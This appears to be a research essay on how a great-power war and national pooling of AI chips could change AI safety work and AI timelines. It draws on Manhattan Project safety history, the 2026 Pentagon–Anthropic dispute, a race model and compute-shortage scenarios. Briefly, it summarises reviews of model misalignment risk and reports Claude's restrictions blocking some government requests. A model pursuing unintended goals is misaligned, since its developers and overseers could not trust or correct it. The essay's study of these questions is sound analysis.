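A government that pools its country's AI chips also decides how many go to safety work, meaning research, testing and safeguards to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. No government has run a frontier AI project during a great-power war. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to judge the chance of a worldwide catastrophe in secret and in a hurry. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is a test of whether an AI company can keep its own limits when the military objects to them.

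### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make the nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found that a self-sustaining reaction was extremely unlikely.

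Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first explosion. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release about 17 million electron volts.
2. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so assume the worst, that nuclei fuse nearly every time they touch.
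3. Hot electrons in the gas lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape.
4. Compare the energy gained with the energy lost at each temperature.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The three physicists still called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

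A margin of 1.6 is better than it sounds because the assumptions were so pessimistic. But the calculation couldn't give the probability that the physicists had overlooked something. Compton said in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, though Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a figure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points to the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose designers ignored a reaction in one form of lithium. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as they predicted.

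Studying the question took only a few theorists and no factories. Project leaders also had strong reasons to want the right answer. However, only colleagues on the same project could check the work.

### Radiation and runaway chain reactions

The atomic bomb project had a permanent radiation safety staff early on. In 1942 Compton's laboratory in Chicago set up a health division, which set daily exposure limits and gave workers devices to measure their dose. General Groves chose remote Hanford for the plutonium plants partly because an accident at Oak Ridge could have endangered Knoxville.

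Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found that workers there were storing enriched uranium in ways that could start a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons, so a wet batch can become dangerous at a much smaller size than a dry one. The workers didn't know this, because the Army had not told them what they were making. Richard Feynman, who went to fix the problem, later recalled that Oppenheimer had told him to say, if officers objected, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood how the process worked. The officers relented, and engineers redesigned the storage.

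People outside the plants got much less protection. Spent reactor fuel contains radioactive iodine, half of which decays every eight days, so waiting 60 days before dissolving the fuel cuts the iodine by a factor of about 180. In 1945 Hanford's managers shortened the wait to get plutonium sooner. The plant released several hundred thousand curies of iodine that year, compared with about 15 to 20 curies in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. People living nearby did not learn the scale of the releases until 1986. After the first bomb test in New Mexico, monitors measured heavy fallout near some ranches, but the Army evacuated nobody and told the press that an ammunition dump had exploded.

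Some dangerous practices at Los Alamos continued after the war. In August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a shell around the same core when the screwdriver slipped, and he too received a fatal dose. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death.

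### The Franck Report

Scientists had joined the project largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators knew that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December, but almost everyone else stayed and the work sped up.

In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They wrote that other countries would build atomic bombs within years no matter what the United States kept secret, and that such an attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island.

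Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Secretary of War Henry Stimson. A few days later, four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, told the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. Groves held the petition back until August, and it almost certainly never reached Truman.

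A poll suggests these were not fringe views. In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 15 percent wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

The project's leaders thus gave staff and time to dangers that could kill workers or stop production. They gave little to dangers to people living nearby, and no one in authority was obliged to answer the scientists who worried about an arms race. Franck's group may have been wrong about the demonstration, since one bomb might not have persuaded Japan, but its warning of an arms race proved correct when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

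### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

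Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to defense but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to help make it more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

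The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product could serve. It also feared that Claude might stop working at a critical moment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could alter the model and its safeguards. Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

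Tests could in principle settle the dispute over autonomous weapons, because it is partly about how often a system attacks the wrong target, but not the dispute over surveillance, which is about what a government should be allowed to do. The Pentagon's worry about sudden failure is reasonable, but it applies to every company that keeps retraining its models, including Anthropic's replacements.

### Dropping contract terms or retraining the model

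Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein argues that its reach depends on which of two things the government demands.

The government could demand the existing Claude model without the contractual limits. It would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic would reply that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

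The government could instead order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions the company had built in. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly authorize orders for new products. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger case than the FBI did, because the Act expressly allows some compulsion. But if a company's choices about training count as speech, forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

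This distinction matters for safety because removing a contract term changes who may use a model and for what, whereas retraining could also weaken safeguards that protect everyone else, such as those against help with biological weapons. A wartime court might allow a demand to remove the term and reject a demand to retrain the model, but a company could find it hard to wait for a ruling while its executives risked prosecution.

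### The blacklisting and the courts

On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk instead of carrying out that threat. Amodei says the government had never before applied that label to an American company. Rozenshtein had pointed out in February that it is hard to argue both that a product endangers national security and that the country can't do without it. American forces had begun bombing Iran only days before the declaration, and they were using Claude for intelligence work.

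Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on defense contracts | A broader 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck down the label | The appeals court upheld the label, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term |
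| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, because it could respond afterward |

Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but barred it from punishing Anthropic more widely (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors from doing any business with the company (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

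The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The appeals court's majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covered only deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract.

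Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat an AI company much like a saboteur for restricting a model after finding a dangerous flaw. The Pentagon would still have to show a real risk to its systems, but that would be easier in a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the label applied under the 2018 law remains in effect.

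The Pentagon has already replaced Claude. It had ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by early September, and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that use had stopped. iNews24, a South Korean news site, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, and reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI expanded their work with the Pentagon. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Palantir, a contractor that had built Claude into its software, said the change had no operational impact, though Palantir has a commercial interest in reassuring the Pentagon, its customer.

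Anthropic kept its limits, but its refusal had less effect because the Pentagon could turn to competitors. The Pentagon spent about seven months working on replacements. If a government pooled the leading laboratories into one project, it would have no equally good supplier to turn to, and a refusal by many of the staff could stop the work. Researchers would therefore have more leverage, and the government would have a stronger reason to compel them.

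### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why competing teams might neglect safety. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds advanced AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

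A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' abilities and the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. That is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the second team's expected payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to lower its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, that chance rises to 80 percent.

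If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. The table uses these formulas with *μ* = 1 and averages over the possible leads.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, abilities unknown | Chance of disaster, abilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |

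These numbers illustrate how the effects of war could offset each other, but they are not forecasts. If the United States and China each merged their laboratories, five teams might become two. If enmity stayed the same and the teams knew each other's abilities, that would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. If the war also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance would return to 67 percent. Secrecy would then lower it to 50 percent, because a team that can't tell how close its rival is has less reason to cut safety to the exact level needed to win.

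A large lead also reduces the danger. In the model, the leader can be completely safe once its lead is at least *e*. The United States has about seven times as many AI chips as China, but chips are only part of ability, and American companies' AI models may be only months ahead. A government at war would probably assume the worst about its rival, as Allied scientists did about Germany until 1944.

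Two of the model's other assumptions would hold less well in wartime. The first is that only rivals create pressure to hurry, so a team without a rival has no reason to be unsafe. But the Manhattan Project sped up after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, because they also wanted to end the war with Japan. A government could likewise rush an AI system to the front even if no rival were close to building one. The second assumption is that teams know exactly how safe they are, but AI companies do not.

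### How war could harm safety work

Wartime haste would make it harder to slow down when a model behaves badly. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). In a war, a general waiting for a new model would want a reason for the delay, and the researchers might have only a worrying test result to show.

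Secrecy already limits outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, got extensive access to Anthropic's private data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government at war would have a stronger reason to withhold such evidence.

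But secret work can have independent reviewers. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee on reactor safety under Teller, which was so strict that people joked it existed to prevent reactors. A wartime AI project could give evaluators with security clearances more access than companies now give METR, but it would have to do so deliberately and let them report to someone other than the project's director.

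Reassignment could reduce the share of researchers who work on safety even if nobody orders it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 100 work on safety, half of the safety researchers and half of the others are American citizens, and 90 percent of applicants get clearance. If 80 percent of the other researchers agree to join a classified project but only 50 percent of the safety researchers do, the project gets about 23 safety researchers and 324 others. Safety researchers' share falls from 10 percent to 6.5 percent. The difference in willingness is a guess, and some safety researchers might join because they are worried.

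War would also probably end most talks between the United States and China about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement could survive a war because it is in both countries' interest, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping it. Enemies do sometimes negotiate during a war. Russia and Ukraine made a deal on grain shipments in 2022, though they needed Turkey and the United Nations to mediate. A channel for the United States and China to warn each other about an AI system out of control would be worth keeping open because it would also serve both countries' interests.

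### How war could help

A war that cut off Taiwan's chips could give safety researchers more time. Losing 90 percent of new supply for two years would delay the growth of computing power by about 1.8 years. Researchers could keep studying existing models, and no company could surprise them with a much larger one trained on new chips. But a smaller supply would make chips for safety experiments harder to get, and a government could still pool existing chips for one very large training run.

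Tighter security would make it harder for a rival to steal a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because its security rules kept workers at Oak Ridge from learning about deadly hazards but didn't stop Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall from passing bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Weights may be easier to guard than ideas, since they are held in a few data centers and engineers can limit how fast data leaves.

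The most valuable change could be the government gaining the power to halt AI training. A company that stops training today may lose ground to its competitors, but a government that controlled every large cluster in the country could stop them all within days. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. His order did not stop their production, and he gave it after two cities had been destroyed. A president would probably be less willing to stop AI training while losing a war, especially if the evidence of danger was uncertain.

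### What faster progress would put at stake

That evidence is still weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026, based mainly on the limits of what the models could do and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

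If an AI model is safe only because its abilities are limited, that safety disappears as its abilities grow. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that abilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but judged it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

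A pooled national project could make the change in scale much larger. The Colossus 2 data center alone could carry out a training run about 20 times the size of the largest on record. Researchers would then have a model well beyond those METR reviewed, but might have only the same methods to judge it.

Suppose that at today's pace, models would become too capable for present safeguards in 24 months, and that researchers would need all of that time to develop better ones. Suppose also that models' capabilities grow in step with computing power, and that half as many researchers would take twice as long. The table shows how two kinds of war could change the time available.

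| Situation | Months until better safeguards are needed | Months until they are ready | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Pooling speeds up AI by 10 months, full safety staff | 14 | 24 | −10 |
| Pooling speeds up AI by 10 months, half the staff | 14 | 48 | −34 |
| Loss of chips delays AI by 22 months, full safety staff | 46 | 24 | 22 |
| Loss of chips delays AI by 22 months, half the staff | 46 | 48 | −2 |

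Losing half the safety staff would set safety research back 24 months, slightly more time than it would gain from the chip shortage. The effect could be smaller, because AI agents can do some safety research and a few good ideas may matter more than the number of researchers. It could also be larger, because some dangerous behavior may appear only in models that nobody has built yet, so researchers can't study it in advance.

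## What the cases imply for AI timelines

Whether a war gave safety researchers more or less time would depend on how fast governments could redirect the resources AI needs. Across the ten cases, people redirected existing resources within weeks or months, but anything that needed a new plant took years. Times in the table are counted from the decision or the shock, and those for Taiwan, Arizona, pooling and China are estimates.

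| Case | Resource redirected | First effect | Large effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American war production | Civilian factories, metal, workers | 9 weeks (last civilian car) | 2 years (peak output) | Machine tools, then workers |
| Wartime science | Physicists and chemists | 2 months (radar tests) | 45 months (atomic bomb) | Plants to make bomb material |
| Defense Production Act | Places in the queue | 3 weeks (ventilators) | 5–8 months | What existing plants can make |
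| Gulf war, 2026 | Helium purchases | Weeks, while stocks lasted | About 5 months | Other producers' output |
| War over Taiwan | New AI chips, lost to everyone | Up to 4 months | 1–2 years | Too few plants elsewhere |
| TSMC in Arizona | Chipmaking | About 1 year (second fab) | 3–4 years | Machines and engineers |
| Colossus and Colossus 2 | Empty buildings, mobile generators | 4 months | 16 months (almost a gigawatt) | Electricity and chips |
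| Pooling | Chips already running | Weeks to months | About 18 months (much larger model) | Works only once |
| China | Chinese companies' chips | A few weeks | 2 years or more (new supply) | High-bandwidth memory |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Military work done with Claude | Not reported | About 7 months | Rival suppliers |

The Gulf war did little to slow the growth of compute. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail this growth, though it might slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment. Chip sales up to mid-2026 are consistent with that prediction.

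### Little left to convert

American weapons output grew so fast in the 1940s because the country had idle workers and could divert resources from a huge civilian economy, nearly all of which was on American soil and beyond the reach of enemy bombers.

AI chips have no such reserve. AI companies already buy almost all the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so wafers taken from phone makers would be of little use. Most of the plants are also in Taiwan and South Korea, where the US government has no authority over them and they are within range of Chinese missiles.

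Synthetic rubber is a closer precedent for the loss of Taiwan's chip plants than tanks or aircraft, because the United States had to build new plants to replace a lost foreign supply. That took four years, about as long as it would take to replace Taiwan's plants in the best case.

### Could war make chip supply grow 5.5-fold a year?

New supply of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and past demand shocks multiplied the annual growth factor for production by 1.4 to 2.2. Naively multiplying these figures would give growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year.

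This is at best an upper limit, because the historical factors compare an industry before and after a sudden jump in demand, and AI chips have already had their jump. Sales of AI computing power grew almost sixfold in 2023, above the top of the range, and growth has slowed since.

The results also become implausible within four years. If annual sales grew 3.5-fold a year, they would be 150 times as large in the fourth year, or about 6 billion H100-equivalents. Even if computing power per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, those chips would need around 1,300 gigawatts, more than China's total electricity use today.

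Denain and Rivière found a similar problem when they applied the historical speed-up to humanoid robots. That method gave 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. When they looked at factories and parts instead, 5 to 10 million seemed plausible, and only if suppliers expanded aggressively. The scarcest part was a type of precision gear, which is far easier to make than a chip.

A mobilized government with access to Taiwan could produce some extra chips, mainly by moving memory production from phones and computers to AI. But even keeping supply growing 2.5-fold a year would be hard.

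### From lost compute to lost time

Losing two years of growth in compute could delay advanced AI by less than two years, because researchers also find algorithms that do more with each chip. How much less depends on how fast algorithms improve and on whether they would keep improving if researchers got no more chips for experiments.

The rate of algorithmic progress and its dependence on compute are both uncertain. Estimates of the rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year (*The Closing Window*, 2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process of making a model. It also cites an estimate that experiments, rather than final training runs, took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If experiments need that much, a chip shortage should slow algorithmic progress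 too, as Gundlach and colleagues warn.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which algorithms depend entirely on compute. They measure AI by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an agent completes half the time, counted in hours of human work. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their argument goes as follows:

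1. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Efficiency rises faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, and more slowly as good ideas get harder to find.
3. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growing at a rate proportional to it.
4. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon.

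With growth rates in logarithms, their estimates come to

growth in horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute).

Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 1.8.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods throughout each family. More compute lengthened the horizon at about the same rate in both, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation. This is decent support for the first step, but it comes from only two families and doesn't show how experiments affect algorithms. The gains also leveled off slightly in the largest models, which would mean longer delays if the effect is real.

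They then used OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which its compute grows more slowly after about 2028. With that slowdown, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. A long war would delay them more for the same reason.

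The model leaves out lab staff, but including them changes the result little. If a lab's staff kept growing as before, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

A bigger limitation is that the model assumes AI cannot improve AI without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each one-point rise in an AI model's score made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9 percent per point, and that it is rising. So AI agents would probably soften a chip shortage today without making chips unnecessary, but that could change within a few years.

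The table shows how long a two-year freeze in compute would delay AI progress under different assumptions. Each estimate is based on compute otherwise growing 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of the freeze, compute's share of progress is ln 2.5 ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 3), or 45 percent, and the delay is 45 percent of two years, or about 11 months.

| What algorithms do during the freeze | Delay to AI |
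|---|---|
| Improve 60-fold a year | 4 months |
| Improve 10-fold a year | 7 months |
| Improve threefold a year | 11 months |
| Start at the threefold rate, then slow down because experiments stop growing | 17 months |
| Stop improving | 24 months |

If the same number of experiments brings the same absolute gain each year, as in the fourth row, efficiency rises 3.2-fold in two years instead of ninefold. The last row applies the proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues to a sudden freeze. This is too harsh, because researchers could still run as many experiments as they did the year before. At the other end, the 60-fold estimate comes from a period when labs' compute was growing very fast, so it doesn't show that algorithms would improve that quickly without new chips.

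A delay of 11 to 17 months seems most likely. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses a similar figure in its simulation of a war. It quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which attributes about half of past progress to compute and half to algorithms. With that split, the freeze would cause a 12-month delay.

### Three wars over four years

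The three scenarios below follow the largest American AI project from the end of 2026, when 25 million H100-equivalents are running in the United States and 7 million at OpenAI. In peacetime, that project is a leading lab. Its compute triples in the first year, as OpenAI's spending on compute now does, which gives it about two-fifths of the country's chips. After that, the lab's compute and the national total both double each year.

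Doubling AI computing power each year is slower than the current trend but more realistic over four years. It would require about 15 gigawatts of new IT power in the first year, roughly what American builders now complete annually, and 44 gigawatts in the fourth. Growing 2.5-fold a year would require 130 gigawatts in the fourth year, more than a quarter of average US electricity use.

In wartime the government runs the largest project, with all the country's running chips in the best case and half of them in the worst. The other assumptions are:

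- **Mobilization with Taiwan intact.** Chips keep arriving faster than builders can house them. In the best case data centers come first and builders add 25 gigawatts of IT power in the first year and 33 in the second. In the worst case arms factories come first and builders add 10 and 12. The pace then rises 30 percent a year in both cases.
- **Taiwan cut off.** The United States gets 3 million H100-equivalents a year. In the best case, rebuilding raises this to 7, 17 and 33 million in the second, third and fourth years, and builders also install 10 million chips that had shipped before the war. Ten percent of chips fail each year.
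- **Attacks on homelands.** Strikes, sabotage and blackouts disable a fifth of the chips in the best case and 70 percent in the worst, all in the first year. Three million new ones arrive each year in the best case and none in the worst. The same share fails.

Cells give the largest project's compute in millions of H100-equivalents, and how far it is ahead of the peacetime lab or behind it.

| Scenario | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
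|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime lab | 21 | 42 | 168 |
| Taiwan intact, best case | 66, 20 months ahead | 142, 21 months ahead | 533, 20 months ahead |
| Taiwan intact, worst case | 21, level | 35, 3 months behind | 106, 8 months behind |
| Taiwan cut off, best case | 36, 9 months ahead | 39, 1 month behind | 80, 13 months behind |
| Taiwan cut off, worst case | 13, 5 months behind | 13, 17 months behind | 13, 41 months behind |
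| Attacks, best case | 21, level | 22, 11 months behind | 23, 34 months behind |
| Attacks, worst case | 3, 18 months behind | 3, 31 months behind | 2, 57 months behind |

If Taiwan keeps shipping chips, most of the gain comes from pooling. In the best case, pooling alone puts the project about 15 months ahead after four years, and faster construction adds only 5 more. In the worst case, the project falls behind even though it loses no chips, because arms factories take the electricians and electrical transformers it needs.

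### When pooling stops making up for lost supply

Pooling chips offsets the loss of Taiwan at first. With every American chip and no rebuilding, the project starts with about 25 million H100-equivalents and stays near that level. The peacetime lab, starting with 7 million, would have passed it after about 15 months. If the project had only half the chips, the lab would have passed it after about 6 months. Rebuilding and the backlog together extend the project's lead to about 22 months.

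After that, the gap widens every month, and only new plants or better algorithms can close it.

The best case also depends on South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. According to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026), a war over Taiwan would cut output in the first year by 23 percent in South Korea and 14.7 percent in Japan, compared with 6.6 percent in the United States. Suppliers in economies hit that hard might not expand on schedule. On the other hand, the same article puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 percent. If only that much supply disappeared, about 1.4 years of growth would be lost in the first two years, rather than the 1.8 years lost if 90 percent disappeared.

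A settlement might bring chips back sooner. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could use a blockade to bargain for looser export controls or even access to TSMC's technology, and that a US government with little interest in advanced AI might agree. Both American labs and their Chinese rivals would then get their chip supply back.

Attacks on the homelands leave much less computing power to pool. They also make pooling dangerous, since gathering the most important work at a few large sites makes those sites obvious targets. Berg and Ho point out that a war could make a government push harder for a national project while also cutting off its supply of chips. After heavy attacks on the power grid, greater government determination wouldn't help much.

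Delays to AI should be shorter than delays to compute. The ranges below are the four-year figures multiplied by 45 percent if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and by about 80 percent if they slow down as they would in a four-year freeze.

| Scenario | Effect on AI after four years |
|---|---|
| Mobilization with Taiwan intact | From 16 months ahead to 6 months behind |
| Taiwan cut off | 6 to 32 months behind |
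| Attacks on homelands | 15 to 45 months behind |

The 16-month figure is generous because it requires the government to take every AI chip in the country and researchers to use them all well. Nine months or less seems more likely. The scenarios also cover only four years, and a country whose chip plants and power grid were in ruins would keep falling behind after that.

### Why a late war would matter less

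Suppose advanced AI needs the compute a leading lab would have one year after the war begins, or 21 million H100-equivalents. The United States already has more than that running, so a pooled project could start with enough even if Taiwan's plants were gone. If advanced AI needs what the lab would have after two years, or 42 million, then in the best case a project without Taiwan's plants would reach that about three months late. If it needs what the lab would have after four years, or 168 million, that project would have less than half of that by then.

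So an early war would delay advanced AI more than a later one, because more of the growth in computing power is still to come. AI agents widen this gap, because if they come close to doing AI research on their own, a country can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback from AI to AI research is already getting stronger. Several more fabs should also be running in Arizona by 2030, which would reduce the effect of a later war.

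Two other factors, however, would make a later war slow AI more. As the leading labs acquire more of the country's chips, a government can add less computing power by pooling the rest. And the closer AI seems to deciding the war, the more reason each side has to bomb the other's data centers. A late war would probably delay AI little if it were fought over Taiwan's status, but it could delay AI a great deal if it were fought over AI itself.

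### How forecasters treat war

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders broke their forecast into ten steps and multiplied the probabilities. They gave war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a 30 percent chance of derailing AI, the same as regulation. They gave pandemics and delays caused by AI itself 10 percent each, and severe depressions 5 percent. Together, these estimates implied a 38 percent chance that none of the five would derail AI.

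War contributes little to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion, since dropping the war step would raise their total only from 0.4 percent to about 0.6 percent. Their 30 percent chance that war derails AI also looks high for a deadline 20 years away. A war in 2028 that delayed AI by three years would leave plenty of time before 2043, so a war would have to come late or do far more damage than a blockade to count as a derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't assume that advanced AI is impossible without TSMC.

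Most AI forecasters don't estimate the probability of war, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. Its main example is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose overall forecasts don't mention war. When forecasters' scenarios do include a war, it is usually a conflict over AI. In one, China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI program. The author thinks it is reasonable to leave war out of a model, but wants forecasters to say when they do this and to estimate how likely war is. That seems right, because China's leaders could attack Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

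Forecasting sites put the odds well above zero. The dates below are when the forecasts stood at these levels.

| Event | Source | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus, July 2025 | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| Full-scale invasion | Manifold, May 2026 | – | 32% | – |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus, June 2025 | – | 40% | 70% |

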